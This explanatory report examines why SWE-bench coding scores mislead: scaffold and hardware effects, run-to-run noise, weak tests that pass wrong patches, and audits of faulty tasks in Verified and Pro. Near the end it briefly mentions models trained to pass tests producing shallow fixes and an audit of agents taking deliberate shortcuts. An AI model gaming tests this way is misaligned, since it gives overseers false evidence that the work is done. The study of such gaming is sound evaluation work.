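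Some observers suspected a commercial motive when OpenAI dropped Verified. The Decoder suggested that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, particularly open-source models, look better than they are, so a company might gain by retiring it. The timing is consistent with that motive, since an Anthropic model held the top score on Verified while GPT-5.2 had set a record on Pro. Later reporting fits less well. In R&D World's June comparison, Anthropic's models led on Pro by a wide margin and were the only ones with a score on Verified, yet Anthropic's November table includes neither benchmark. A model that scores 95.5% on Verified has fewer than 25 tasks left to gain, which is enough to explain why a company would lose interest in promoting its score.

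SWE-bench Verified is still in use. Vals AI published results for GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026, seven months after OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores.

### What a developer's own score can show

An honestly reported score of 80% means that the company's model, in a setup the company chose, wrote patches that passed the required tests on four out of five tasks. This was newsworthy in 2025, when many people doubted that any system could do it. A high score is good evidence that a result is achievable, but much weaker evidence for ranking one developer's model above another's.

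Sampling error is part of the reason. Treat the 500 tasks as a sample of similar repairs, and the standard error of a score *p* is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / 500),

which at 80% comes to 1.8 points. The 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way, more than half of the whole gain that OpenAI described as a slowdown. Two models that attempt the same tasks can be compared more precisely than this, but only by someone who has the result for each task. Cognition's release of Devin's patches made such a check possible. A single percentage in a launch table does not.

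Developers also choose which tasks to count. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 Verified tasks because the others did not run reliably on its systems. Its reported score of 74.9% therefore represents about 357 solved tasks. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 omitted tasks, it would have scored 71.5% on the full set, a point below Anthropic's reported score for Claude Opus 4. If it had solved them all, it would have scored 76%. The omission was reasonable, but it covered 4.6% of the benchmark, which was larger than GPT-5's reported lead.

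Reported scores also depend on the settings used. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported the highest scores it obtained at any effort level (how much the model reasons before it answers), while Anthropic generally reports its models' scores at the highest effort available. For FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and avoid needless test files. OpenAI said the wording resembled what its Codex product already uses and that it had not tuned the instruction for the benchmark. Astra scored 53.3% on the main version of FrontierCode 1.1, compared with 53.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 5, so even a small effect from the instruction could have changed the order.

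Two entries in a table are sometimes the same model. R&D World lists Fable 5 at 95.0% and Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, but the two share their weights. The difference is that Fable 5 routes requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 when a safety filter flags them.

Outside testers can remove some of this freedom. CAIS runs every model on Pro in the same setup. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) instead reports the scaffold with each score. GPT-6 Astra gets 67 in Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 gets 70 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These scores show a buyer which combination of model and scaffold works best, but a researcher who wants to measure the model's contribution still has to hold the scaffold fixed.

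None of these checks is possible for the private tests that have partly replaced SWE-bench. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed 63.9% of its internal database migration tasks, against 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the launch page does not describe the tasks or how they were marked. On the same page, the trading firm Jane Street says that Astra achieved state-of-the-art results on its "internal coding benchmarks", but does not name the benchmarks or give any scores.

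Companies have sound reasons to build private benchmarks. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer profile of the coding tool Cursor, recounts how Cursor's evaluation team found that public scores increasingly diverged from developers' reactions to models, and built its own benchmark in response. A private test is also harder for models to memorize than one whose answers are on GitHub. It may well be the best evidence available to the company that owns it. Everyone else has to trust that the tasks were hard, the marking was fair, and the company would have published the score even if it had fallen.

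## Controlled reruns: what the agent software and the machine add to a score

A launch score depends on the model, its scaffold, the computer it ran on and luck. Researchers can separate their effects by keeping the model fixed and changing something else.

### An interface built for a language model

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), from the Princeton group behind SWE-bench, was the first large experiment of this kind. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a Linux command line and added commands designed for a language model. The search commands list at most 50 matches and prompt the model to narrow its query if there are more. A file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time. An edit command replaces a range of lines, runs a linter (a program that spots errors in code), and immediately displays the result. If the linter finds a serious error, the scaffold discards the edit and prompts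 the model to try again. The scaffold also shortens all but the last five command outputs to one line each, to save space in the model's context.

GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of the full benchmark (286 tasks) with the scaffold, compared with 1.31% using the 2023 method of one prompt and one patch. The scaffold alone therefore raised the score more than ninefold, at about twelve times the cost. That makes Cognition's sevenfold increase with Devin look less remarkable.

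On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.7% with a single prompt, 11.0% with an ordinary command line and 18.0% with SWE-agent. A little over half of the total gain therefore came from letting the model run commands. The paper's introduction attributes 10.7 points to SWE-agent's interface, but that figure compares SWE-agent with a command-line agent that was not given a worked example. The interface adds 7 points if both agents get the example and 9 if neither does.

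Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Score on Lite |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full history kept in context | 15.0% |
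| No worked example | 16.3% |

Showing search results one by one, as many code editors do for human users, was worse than offering no search command. The model tended to page through every match until it had used up its budget. The smaller differences in the table are less trustworthy, since 1.7 points on Lite is only five tasks.

### Simpler scaffolds

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the model needed to direct its own work. Their scaffold is a fixed pipeline that shows the model the issue and a list of the project's files, then narrows the search to three files, then to particular classes and functions, and then to the places to edit. The model writes 40 candidate patches, and the pipeline submits one.

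With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 32.0% of Lite, compared with 18.3% for SWE-agent, and 38.8% of Verified, compared with 23.2%. It also cost less, at $0.70 per task on Lite against $2.53. The comparison was not fully controlled, because Xia and colleagues took the SWE-agent figures from published results instead of rerunning it, and SWE-agent submitted its only patch while Agentless picked from 40. Even so, the result is a problem for reading the resolved rate as a measure of autonomy, because the model in Agentless never chose its next step and still outscored the same model in SWE-agent, where it chose every step. That freedom did seem to help when an issue gave no clue to where the fault was, since the leading commercial agents did better than Agentless on those issues.

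In 2025 the SWE-bench team built mini-SWE-agent, a simpler agent that keeps the loop but drops the special commands. It is about 100 lines of Python that pass the model's commands to a shell and return the output. The team wanted to compare models fairly. It says the main leaderboard can't do this because entries range from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them.

This bare setup is enough for recent models to score highly on Verified. The project page for *mini-swe-agent* reports 74% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By September 2026, Vals AI had used the same agent to measure 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier, GPT-4 Turbo, given only a shell, had resolved 11% of the small repairs in Lite. A high score from a 100-line scaffold is better evidence about the model than the same score from an elaborate product.

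The choice of scaffold still affects scores, though. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that it makes a difference on Verified of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, and that the effect is larger for weaker models. Figures in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* fit that pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 77.8% and 79.0% in three scaffolds, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent to 76.0% in SWE-agent.

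More tools can also lower a score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that Devstral-2, an open-weight coding model from Mistral, resolved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in one with more features.

A uniform scaffold, like the one CAIS uses for SWE-Bench Pro, makes it fair to rank models against each other, but it doesn't show the best that each model can do. A safety assessor, who worries more about underestimating a model, should want its score in the scaffold where it performs best.

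### Several attempts and a chooser

Part of Agentless's advantage came from its 40 patches, because extra attempts raise a score. Suppose a model always solves 20 of 100 tasks, never solves 40, and solves each of the remaining 40 half the time. With one attempt per task, it solves an average of 20 + 20 = 40 tasks, or 40%.

Now let it make five attempts at each task. On a task that it solves half the time, the chance that all five fail is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so on average at least one patch works for 38.75 of those 40 tasks. The system still has to submit a single patch:

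- A random choice scores 40%, as before.
- A chooser that picks a working patch three times out of four, when the attempts include one, scores 20 + 0.75 × 38.75 ≈ 49%.
- A perfect chooser scores 20 + 38.75 ≈ 59%.

Agentless chose which patch to submit in stages. Submitting the most common patch resolved 25.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite. Discarding patches that broke existing tests raised this to 27.0%, and adding tests that the model had written to reproduce the bug raised it to 32.0%. Picking a correct patch whenever there was one among the candidates would have resolved 42.0%.

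Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, and pass@*k* is the share solved by at least one of *k* attempts. In six runs of SWE-agent on Lite, pass@1 was 17.9% and pass@6 was 32.7%. The pass@6 figure assumes a perfect method of choosing among the six patches, in effect one that uses the hidden tests, which nobody has for a new bug. A system that chooses among its own patches without those tests has a legitimate score, but it should be ranked separately from systems that made only one attempt.

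Bjarnason and colleagues also report the share of tasks that a system solves on every attempt, which matters more to someone who plans to run it unsupervised. DeepSWE-preview, a smaller open-weight model, solved 34.4% of Verified tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Devstral-2 was more consistent, solving 63.5% on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once and 49.1% in all five.

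### Luck within one setup

Those figures come from a study of how much scores vary between runs of the same setup. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times on all 500 Verified tasks. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, did not help, because the software and hardware that serve a model introduce tiny numerical differences. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning on a Django task was identical for 93 tokens, until one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

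Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each system, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Their models scored between about 16% and 64%, and a model near the ceiling has less room to vary.

### The computer it runs on

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* examined how hardware affects scores. Anthropic had noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Each task comes with recommended amounts of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut a task down as soon as it exceeded these amounts, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief spikes above them.

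Anthropic ran one Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, under six resource settings, ranging from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. From the strictest setting to the uncapped one, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the model's score rose by 6 points.

Up to about three times the recommended amounts, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and the score barely moved because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6, because the model could use methods that had been impossible before. For example, on one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large Python packages. With tight limits, the machine runs out of memory during the installation, and only a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed.

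The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic gives no significance test for that figure, though scores rose with each increase in memory.

Leading systems' scores often differ by less than this. In the ranking reproduced in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the top ten entries score between 84.7% and 77.3%, so losing 6 points would drop the first to eighth place. On Verified, the top three models in Vals AI's September results were 0.8 points apart. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of any lead under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

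The maintainers of Terminal-Bench revised 28 tasks in May (Terminal-Bench, 2026), and some of the largest gains came on tasks whose resources had been unsuitable. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, with the method for setting that version's resource limits.

A model's score can depend more on what the machine lets it look up than on how much memory the machine has. When the coding-tool company Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

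### Epoch AI's reruns

Epoch AI tries to hold all of this constant. It runs models on Verified in a simple loop with a shell and two editing tools, blocks network access, and deletes the project history written after each issue. It also sets the limits on how much text a model may process high enough that models rarely reach them.

Epoch's evaluation uses 484 of the 500 tasks, leaving out unreliable ones, such as those whose tests need the internet. Leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, if a model solved all 484 and none of the other 16. The real effect is probably tiny, since systems in the SWE-bench team's runs had solved 11 of the 16 at least once. Epoch calculates that without those tasks, GPT-5 mini's score on the team's leaderboard would go from 59.9% to 59.8%.

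Epoch's own improvements had a much larger effect. On February 12, 2026, it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits and retested the main models. Epoch says scores rose "significantly" for the same models, but its changelog does not give the size of the rise. Because three things changed at once, nobody can tell which was responsible. Epoch's default chart now leaves out the older results, which is sensible, since a line through both sets would show the effect of the upgrade as progress in the models.

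The upgrade did not close the gap with developers' own figures. gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists GPT-5.1 at 68% on Epoch's scaffold, compared with the 76.3% OpenAI reported. It lists GPT-5.2 at 74%, six points below its launch score.

### How large a gap has to be

Even when two models are tested under identical conditions, their scores have sampling error because the benchmark has only 500 tasks. At a score of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points, which already includes random variation from a single run. If only the two percentages are known, the standard error of their difference is √2 × 1.8 ≈ 2.5 points, so the models have to be about 5 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

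Comparing two models task by task can reveal smaller differences, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't help show which is better. If the models' results differ on 50 of the 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference in their scores is roughly √50 / 500, or 1.4 percentage points, so a gap of about 3 points is enough to distinguish them.

When two companies each measure their own model, a lead of 1 or 2 points is no reason to think one model is better. A lead of 5 to 10 points probably isn't chance, but it could easily come from differences in the scaffold, since GPT-5.1's score varies by 8 points depending on who runs it. The same lead is good evidence that one model solves more of these tasks if both models ran in the same scaffold on matched machines.

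The long rise in scores is harder to attribute to the agent software or the machine. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in mini-SWE-agent by Wizwand's figures, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in the same agent no more than nine months later. The effects of chance and extra memory are far too small to explain a 19-point gain, and mini-SWE-agent had hardly any tools to improve.

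## Wrong patches that pass: studies of weak tests and leaked solutions

Scores have risen because more patches pass the required tests, but some of those patches are wrong. Several research groups have rechecked passing patches, and they estimate that about 11% to 22% of those on SWE-bench Verified are wrong, depending mostly on what they accepted as proof of an error.

### How a wrong patch gets through

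SWE-bench relies on maintainers' tests to catch every mistake in someone else's attempt at a bug fix, but the tests were written for a narrower purpose. A maintainer who writes one already has a fix, so the test only has to show that this fix works and to fail if someone later undoes it.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django. The task changes how Django passes a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. The new method accepts only text, so the gold patch converts the password to text first. The hidden test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five AI-written patches passed without the conversion, although they would fail on a password stored as a number.

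A patch can also pass despite breaking something that an existing test would catch, because the evaluation software runs only the test files that the original pull request edited. Another Django task asks for session data in an older format under a certain setting. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found that an agent's patch for this task passed the benchmark's tests but failed another of Django's own tests, apparently because the existing decoder could not read what the new code wrote.

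Researchers who study automated program repair knew about this problem long before language models. They call a patch that passes its tests "plausible" rather than correct. In one early study that Wang and colleagues cite, only 11 of 84 plausible patches for a set of Java bugs were correct. Older repair tools had access to the tests and could search for any edit that passed them. SWE-bench hides its tests, so the wrong patches that pass are mostly ordinary mistakes that the tests miss.

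### Reading the patches by hand

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue et al., 2024) studied GPT-4 running in SWE-agent, then the best open-source entry on the leaderboard. The published results listed 286 tasks on the full benchmark as solved, and the researchers kept the 251 whose logs confirmed that every test had passed. Three researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch and the issue, then settled disagreements with the rest of the team.

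| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The issue or its comments gave the solution | 82 | 32.7% |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.7% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.7% |
| Changed a different file or function from the gold patch | 9 | 3.6% |
| Correct, but different from the gold patch | 76 | 30.3% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the gold patch | 15 | 6.0% |

They called the first four groups suspicious and counted only the last two as solved, which cut the score from 12.47% (286 of 2,294 tasks) to 3.97% (the 91 patches judged correct). Elsewhere the paper gives 5.49%, which matches the 126 tasks left after subtracting the 160 suspicious patches from the original 286. The 35 tasks with unclear logs seem to explain the difference.

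On Verified, the agent passed 112 tasks. The researchers judged 14 of those patches incorrect and 11 incomplete, and found leaked solutions for another 37. Excluding all of these lowered the score from 22.4% to 10.0%. On Lite, the agent passed 54 tasks, and excluding 5 incorrect patches, 3 incomplete ones and 18 with leaked solutions lowered the score from 18% to 9.33%. Incorrect and incomplete patches made up 22% of the agent's passes on Verified, compared with 27% on the full benchmark, so Verified was only a little better at rejecting wrong patches. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI had asked its reviewers only about tests that reject correct patches.

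These drops overstate the problem because a patch copied from an issue can still be correct, and leaked solutions make up 60% of the discounted passes on Verified and 69% on Lite. Discounting only the incorrect and incomplete fixes gives a score of 17.4% on Verified and 15.3% on Lite.

Leaks are a different problem, because a task that includes its own fix does not test whether a model can find the cause of the bug. One SymPy report, like the Django username report, contains the code for the fix. Someone who wants to know what a model can do alone should score such tasks separately. But the number of leaks is uncertain. Aleithan and colleagues counted solutions posted in the comments because, they argued, models receive them. The standard task contains only the issue's title and body, so SWE-agent may never have received some of the leaked answers. The study also did not compare success rates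 on tasks with and without a leak, which would show how much the leaks had raised the score.

Some of the other labels are doubtful too. A bug can sensibly be fixed in more than one place, so a change to a different file is weak evidence of an error. One of the "incorrect" patches lets a program loop backwards through a type of set that Django stores as a dictionary. Aleithan and colleagues say the outputs differ because the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary and the model's patch reverses only its keys. But reversing a dictionary in Python returns only its keys, so if their description is right, both patches produce the same items.

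They also built a new benchmark, SWE-Bench+, from 548 issues that were posted after the models' training data ended and that did not include a solution. GPT-4 in SWE-agent passed the tests on 32 of these tasks, or 5.8%, but its score fell to 0.55% after the same manual check. The 0.55% has been compared with the leaderboard's 12.47%, which is based on tests alone. Fourteen of the rejected patches had merely changed a different file or function, and the categories listed for this agent add up to 20 patches instead of 32, so the 0.55% is not reliable enough to draw conclusions from.

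### Tests that tell two patches apart

Wang and colleagues relied less on reading patches. They studied 877 passing patches for SWE-bench Verified from three agents, CodeStory (which scored 62.2% on the benchmark), Learn-by-interact (60.2%) and OpenHands (53.0%).

They began by running every test file in each project, ignoring tests that gave inconsistent results on the gold patch and failures that concerned only code style. Even so, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the gold patch passed. Removing them lowered the three scores by an average of 4.5 points. This is the most solid result in these studies because the projects' own developers wrote the tests.

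The researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to look for errors that the developers' tests also miss. It finds functions that the two patches affect, then prompts a language model with both patches and the surrounding code to write a test that one patch passes and the other fails. It runs each such test 20 times on both versions to exclude random failures. PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Of these, 215 had passed all the developers' tests.

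The SymPy task sympy-22714 shows what such a test can reveal. SymPy lets users turn off automatic simplification, but with it off, creating the point (1, 2) failed with the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The code checked each coordinate `a` by computing its imaginary part, `im(a)`. For the number 1, this is normally 0, which Python treats as false, so the code raised no error. With simplification off, SymPy returned an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so the check rejected every point.

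The gold patch changes the condition to `im(a).is_zero is False`, which raises the error only when SymPy can determine that the imaginary part isn't zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever simplification is off. Both patches allow the point (1, 2) and pass the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff's test tries to create a point whose first coordinate is the imaginary unit, with simplification off. The gold patch correctly raises the error, while CodeStory's patch creates a point that SymPy should reject.

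Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issue descriptions did not specify the intended behavior. In one Matplotlib task, for example, the two patches differ in whether a saved figure still has its drawing surface after reloading.

To estimate the total, they applied the 22-in-77 rate to all 260 patches and added 23 that had failed the developers' tests without PatchDiff noticing a difference:

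(22/77 × 260 + 23) / 877 ≈ 11%

By this estimate, wrong patches had inflated the three scores by an average of 6.4 points (6.2 in the abstract). With only 77 patches inspected, sampling error alone gives a range of about 8% to 14% for the share of wrong patches. The estimate also counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the share would be 31% and the inflation 18 points.

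### Strengthening the tests automatically

Unlike a manual review, a new test can be added to the benchmark to check every later submission. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests and flagged a task when the gold patch and a model's patch gave different results. Two of the researchers then reviewed each case and found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite. One of these tasks required a curve-fitting tool to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both columns at once, so a patch from IBM's agent passed even though it raised an error when only one column had missing values.

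UTBoost also fixed the marking software, which reads the printed log to determine which tests passed. Some of Django's test names run over two lines, and the software had recorded descriptions such as "Regression for #9362" as test names. This fix alone exposed 79 patches on Verified that should have failed, nearly half of all the wrong patches UTBoost found there.

Together, the new tests and the repaired software reclassified 169 passing patches on Verified and 176 on Lite. The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 entries on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on Lite, though the scores changed little. Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the entry that had been second.

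SWE-ABS strengthened the tests far more. GPT-5 first writes tests for parts of the changed code that the existing tests never run. It then adds a subtle fault to the gold patch, and if the faulty version still passes, it writes a test to catch the fault. One such fault made a data reader in Astropy accept the words "NO" and "no" but not "No". The system also makes harmless variations of the gold patch and loosens any test that rejects them.

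The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from Verified's top 30 entries. Half of the tasks had at least one patch that no longer passed. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, and all 30 entries changed rank. The leader, ByteDance's TRAE agent, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth, while an agent using Gemini 3 Pro rose from second to first with 65.4%. Only 8.4 points had separated first place from thirtieth, so small differences in how much each score fell could change the order.

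The harder tasks in SWE-Bench Pro did not have better tests. On 150 of them that at least one agent had passed, the same method lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points.

### Different from the gold patch but acceptable

All of these methods use the gold patch as a reference, and a gold patch contains decisions that the issue does not require. One pytest task concerns a crash when the program displays a certain kind of data. The gold patch also shortens the displayed text to 42 characters, and SWE-ABS at first produced a test that enforced this limit, which would reject a correct fix that left the text longer.

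Yu, Cao and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand, found tests of this sort in 53, and rewrote or removed those tests. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that this is a share of tasks and does not measure how many good patches the tests reject. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the rejections from 2,184 to 1,683, or about 15% of the passing patches.

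A later check suggests that other unfair tests remained. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used AI agents to help recheck the labels of 90 Django patches against written rules, 60 that SWE-ABS's tests had rejected and 30 that they had accepted. They found that eight of the rejected patches were correct, and that most of these had failed because a test required a particular function name or message. Three of the accepted patches were wrong.

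They then had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether the issue requires the behavior that each remaining rejected patch got wrong. The answer was yes for 6 of the 52 patches, no for 32 and unclear for 14. Taken at face value, these answers would undermine most of SWE-ABS's rejections, but no person checked them. The question is also too narrow. Nobody writing an issue would think to mention that SymPy must keep refusing imaginary coordinates, but a patch that makes SymPy accept them is still wrong.

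A patch is wrong if it fails to do what the issue asks or breaks something that worked before, so lacking a 42-character limit that the issue didn't ask for doesn't make it wrong. By that standard, Wang and colleagues' figure of 7.8%, the share of patches that failed the projects' own tests, is well established for the three agents they studied, and their estimate of 11% is reasonable. SWE-ABS's 20% is probably too high, though its tests found real errors that the others missed.

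A system that works without supervision would have to catch such errors itself, and AI reviews and AI-written tests do not do this reliably. Claude Opus 5.5, at its high effort setting, reviewed the 90 Django patches with access to the code and could run its own tests. It accepted 25 of the 55 patches that Shen and colleagues finally classed as wrong and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. Some of those 25 may have been acceptable, given the doubts about the labels. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an experiment with older models in which, among patches that had passed AI-generated tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden tests. These failure rates rose to 25% and 36% when the models revised their patches to satisfy the generated tests.

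### Whether stronger models make fewer of these errors

As models improve, they should handle more of the unusual cases that weak tests skip, which would lower the share of wrong patches among those that pass. But better models also pass harder tasks, where a patch can be partly right in more ways. Yu, Cao and colleagues suspect that training models to pass tests also encourages shallow fixes.

Their results for models in mini-SWE-agent allow a rough comparison. The last column divides the fall in each score by the original score.

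| Model | Original score on Verified | Score with SWE-ABS's tests | Share of passes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 40.8% | 24% |
| o3 | 58.4% | 43.8% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.8% | 45.8% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 48.6% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 50.6% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 54.4% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning) | 71.8% | 56.8% | 21% |
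| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 56.8% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% |

The original score more than tripled from the first row to the last, but the share of passes that the new tests rejected fell only from 28% to 22%. Even that decline could be due to chance, because GPT-4o had just 116 passes. The stricter score also more than tripled, so the progress is real in that sense. But the new tests removed 6.4 points in the first row and 16.4 in the last, so the original scores exaggerate the absolute gain.

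The latest submissions in that comparison are from December 2025, and none of these studies ran strengthened tests on the 2026 models that score above 90% on Verified. The closest work is a Scale AI audit by Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026). *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* used AI judges to examine passing runs by models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, but it covers Pro rather than Verified and focuses on deliberate shortcuts. Claude Mythos 5's score on Verified would fall from 95.5% to about 86% if a tenth of its passing patches were wrong, and to about 76% if a fifth were.

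## Correct patches that fail: the 2026 audits of Verified and Pro

Tests can also fail a patch that fixes the issue. The 2024 OpenAI review that produced SWE-bench Verified was set up largely to remove such tests. In February 2026 OpenAI checked how well that review had worked, and in July it audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. It found enough faulty tasks to give up on both benchmarks. But the best models now score higher than these faults should allow, so they must be passing many tests that a good programmer with the same instructions would probably fail.

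### The February audit of Verified

OpenAI began with the failures. It ran its o3 model on Verified 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and a further team rechecked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%:

- 49 tasks (35.5%) had overly strict tests, which demand one particular implementation.
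- 26 tasks (18.8%) had unstated requirements, meaning that the tests check behavior the description never asks for.
- 7 tasks (5.1%) had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model, o3, kept failing. Unfair tests cause failures, so the rate among these tasks can't be applied to Verified as a whole. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall rate would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The true figure is probably higher, since o3 may have passed some unfair tests every time. Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges, which reviewed all 500 tasks, flagged 23%.

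All 82 tasks had survived the 2024 review, strict as it was.

### Two faulty tasks worked through

The task pylint-dev__pylint-4551 has an overly strict test. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in code that show what kind of value a variable holds. Where the code declared `a` as a string, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

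The programmer who made this change put part of it in a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden test file imports that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model makes pyreverse read type hints correctly but calls its function something else, or adds the code to an existing function, Python stops with an error at the import line. None of the tests in the file run, so tests of older features fail too. SWE-bench's creators had tried to filter out tasks whose tests call code that does not exist yet, but they missed this one.

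The task sympy__sympy-18199 has unstated requirements. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for a number *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user noticed that it missed the solution *x* = 0 whenever *a* is a multiple of *p*. In the user's example, *a* is 289 (17 × 17), *n* is 5 and *p* is 17. Both 289 and 0⁵ leave no remainder when divided by 17, but SymPy did not return 0. Fixing this bug takes little more than a check for a remainder of zero.

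The pull request that fixed the bug also closed two other issues, and its release note mentions support for composite moduli (values of *p* that are not prime). Supporting these takes more work because equations can have more solutions. Modulo a prime, *x*² = 4 has at most two solutions, but modulo 15 it has four (2, 7, 8 and 13). The hidden tests cover all three issues, but the model receives the text of only one. OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

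A human contributor would learn of either problem in review. A maintainer would ask for a different function name or explain that the change should also cover composite moduli, and the contributor would revise the patch. SWE-bench allows no revision, so such failures are poor evidence that a model cannot work alone.

### What Scale AI built

When OpenAI dropped Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro because Pro seemed to suffer less from contamination. It had not yet audited Pro's tests.

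The data company Scale AI had released Pro in September 2025. As Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, explained, they wanted tasks that models were unlikely to have seen in training and that looked more like professional work. They pointed out that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need a change of only one or two lines. Pro has 1,865 tasks in three splits:

| Split | Tasks | Where the code comes from | Who can see the tasks |
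|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source repositories | Anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source repositories | Only Scale, which will use them to check for overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from start-ups | Only Scale, which publishes the scores |

The open-source projects all use copyleft licenses such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release it under the same terms. Scale reasoned that AI companies would avoid training on such code for legal reasons. But the public split's code is still on the open web, so the license is only a deterrent.

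SWE-bench Pro's tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The average gold patch changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, about three times as many lines as the average in the original SWE-bench. Scale excluded trivial edits. It also capped each repository at 100 tasks so that no project could dominate the score as Django does on SWE-bench.

OpenAI had thrown out vague issues in 2024, but Scale had people rewrite them. Each task has a problem statement and a list of requirements. Where the tests call new functions or classes, it also has an "interface" that names them, which would have fixed the Pylint task. Deng and colleagues give an example from Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalog of books. The issue is a request to add Google Books as another source of book information. The requirements give the name of the function to write, `stage_from_google_books`, and specify that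 the code should log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match.

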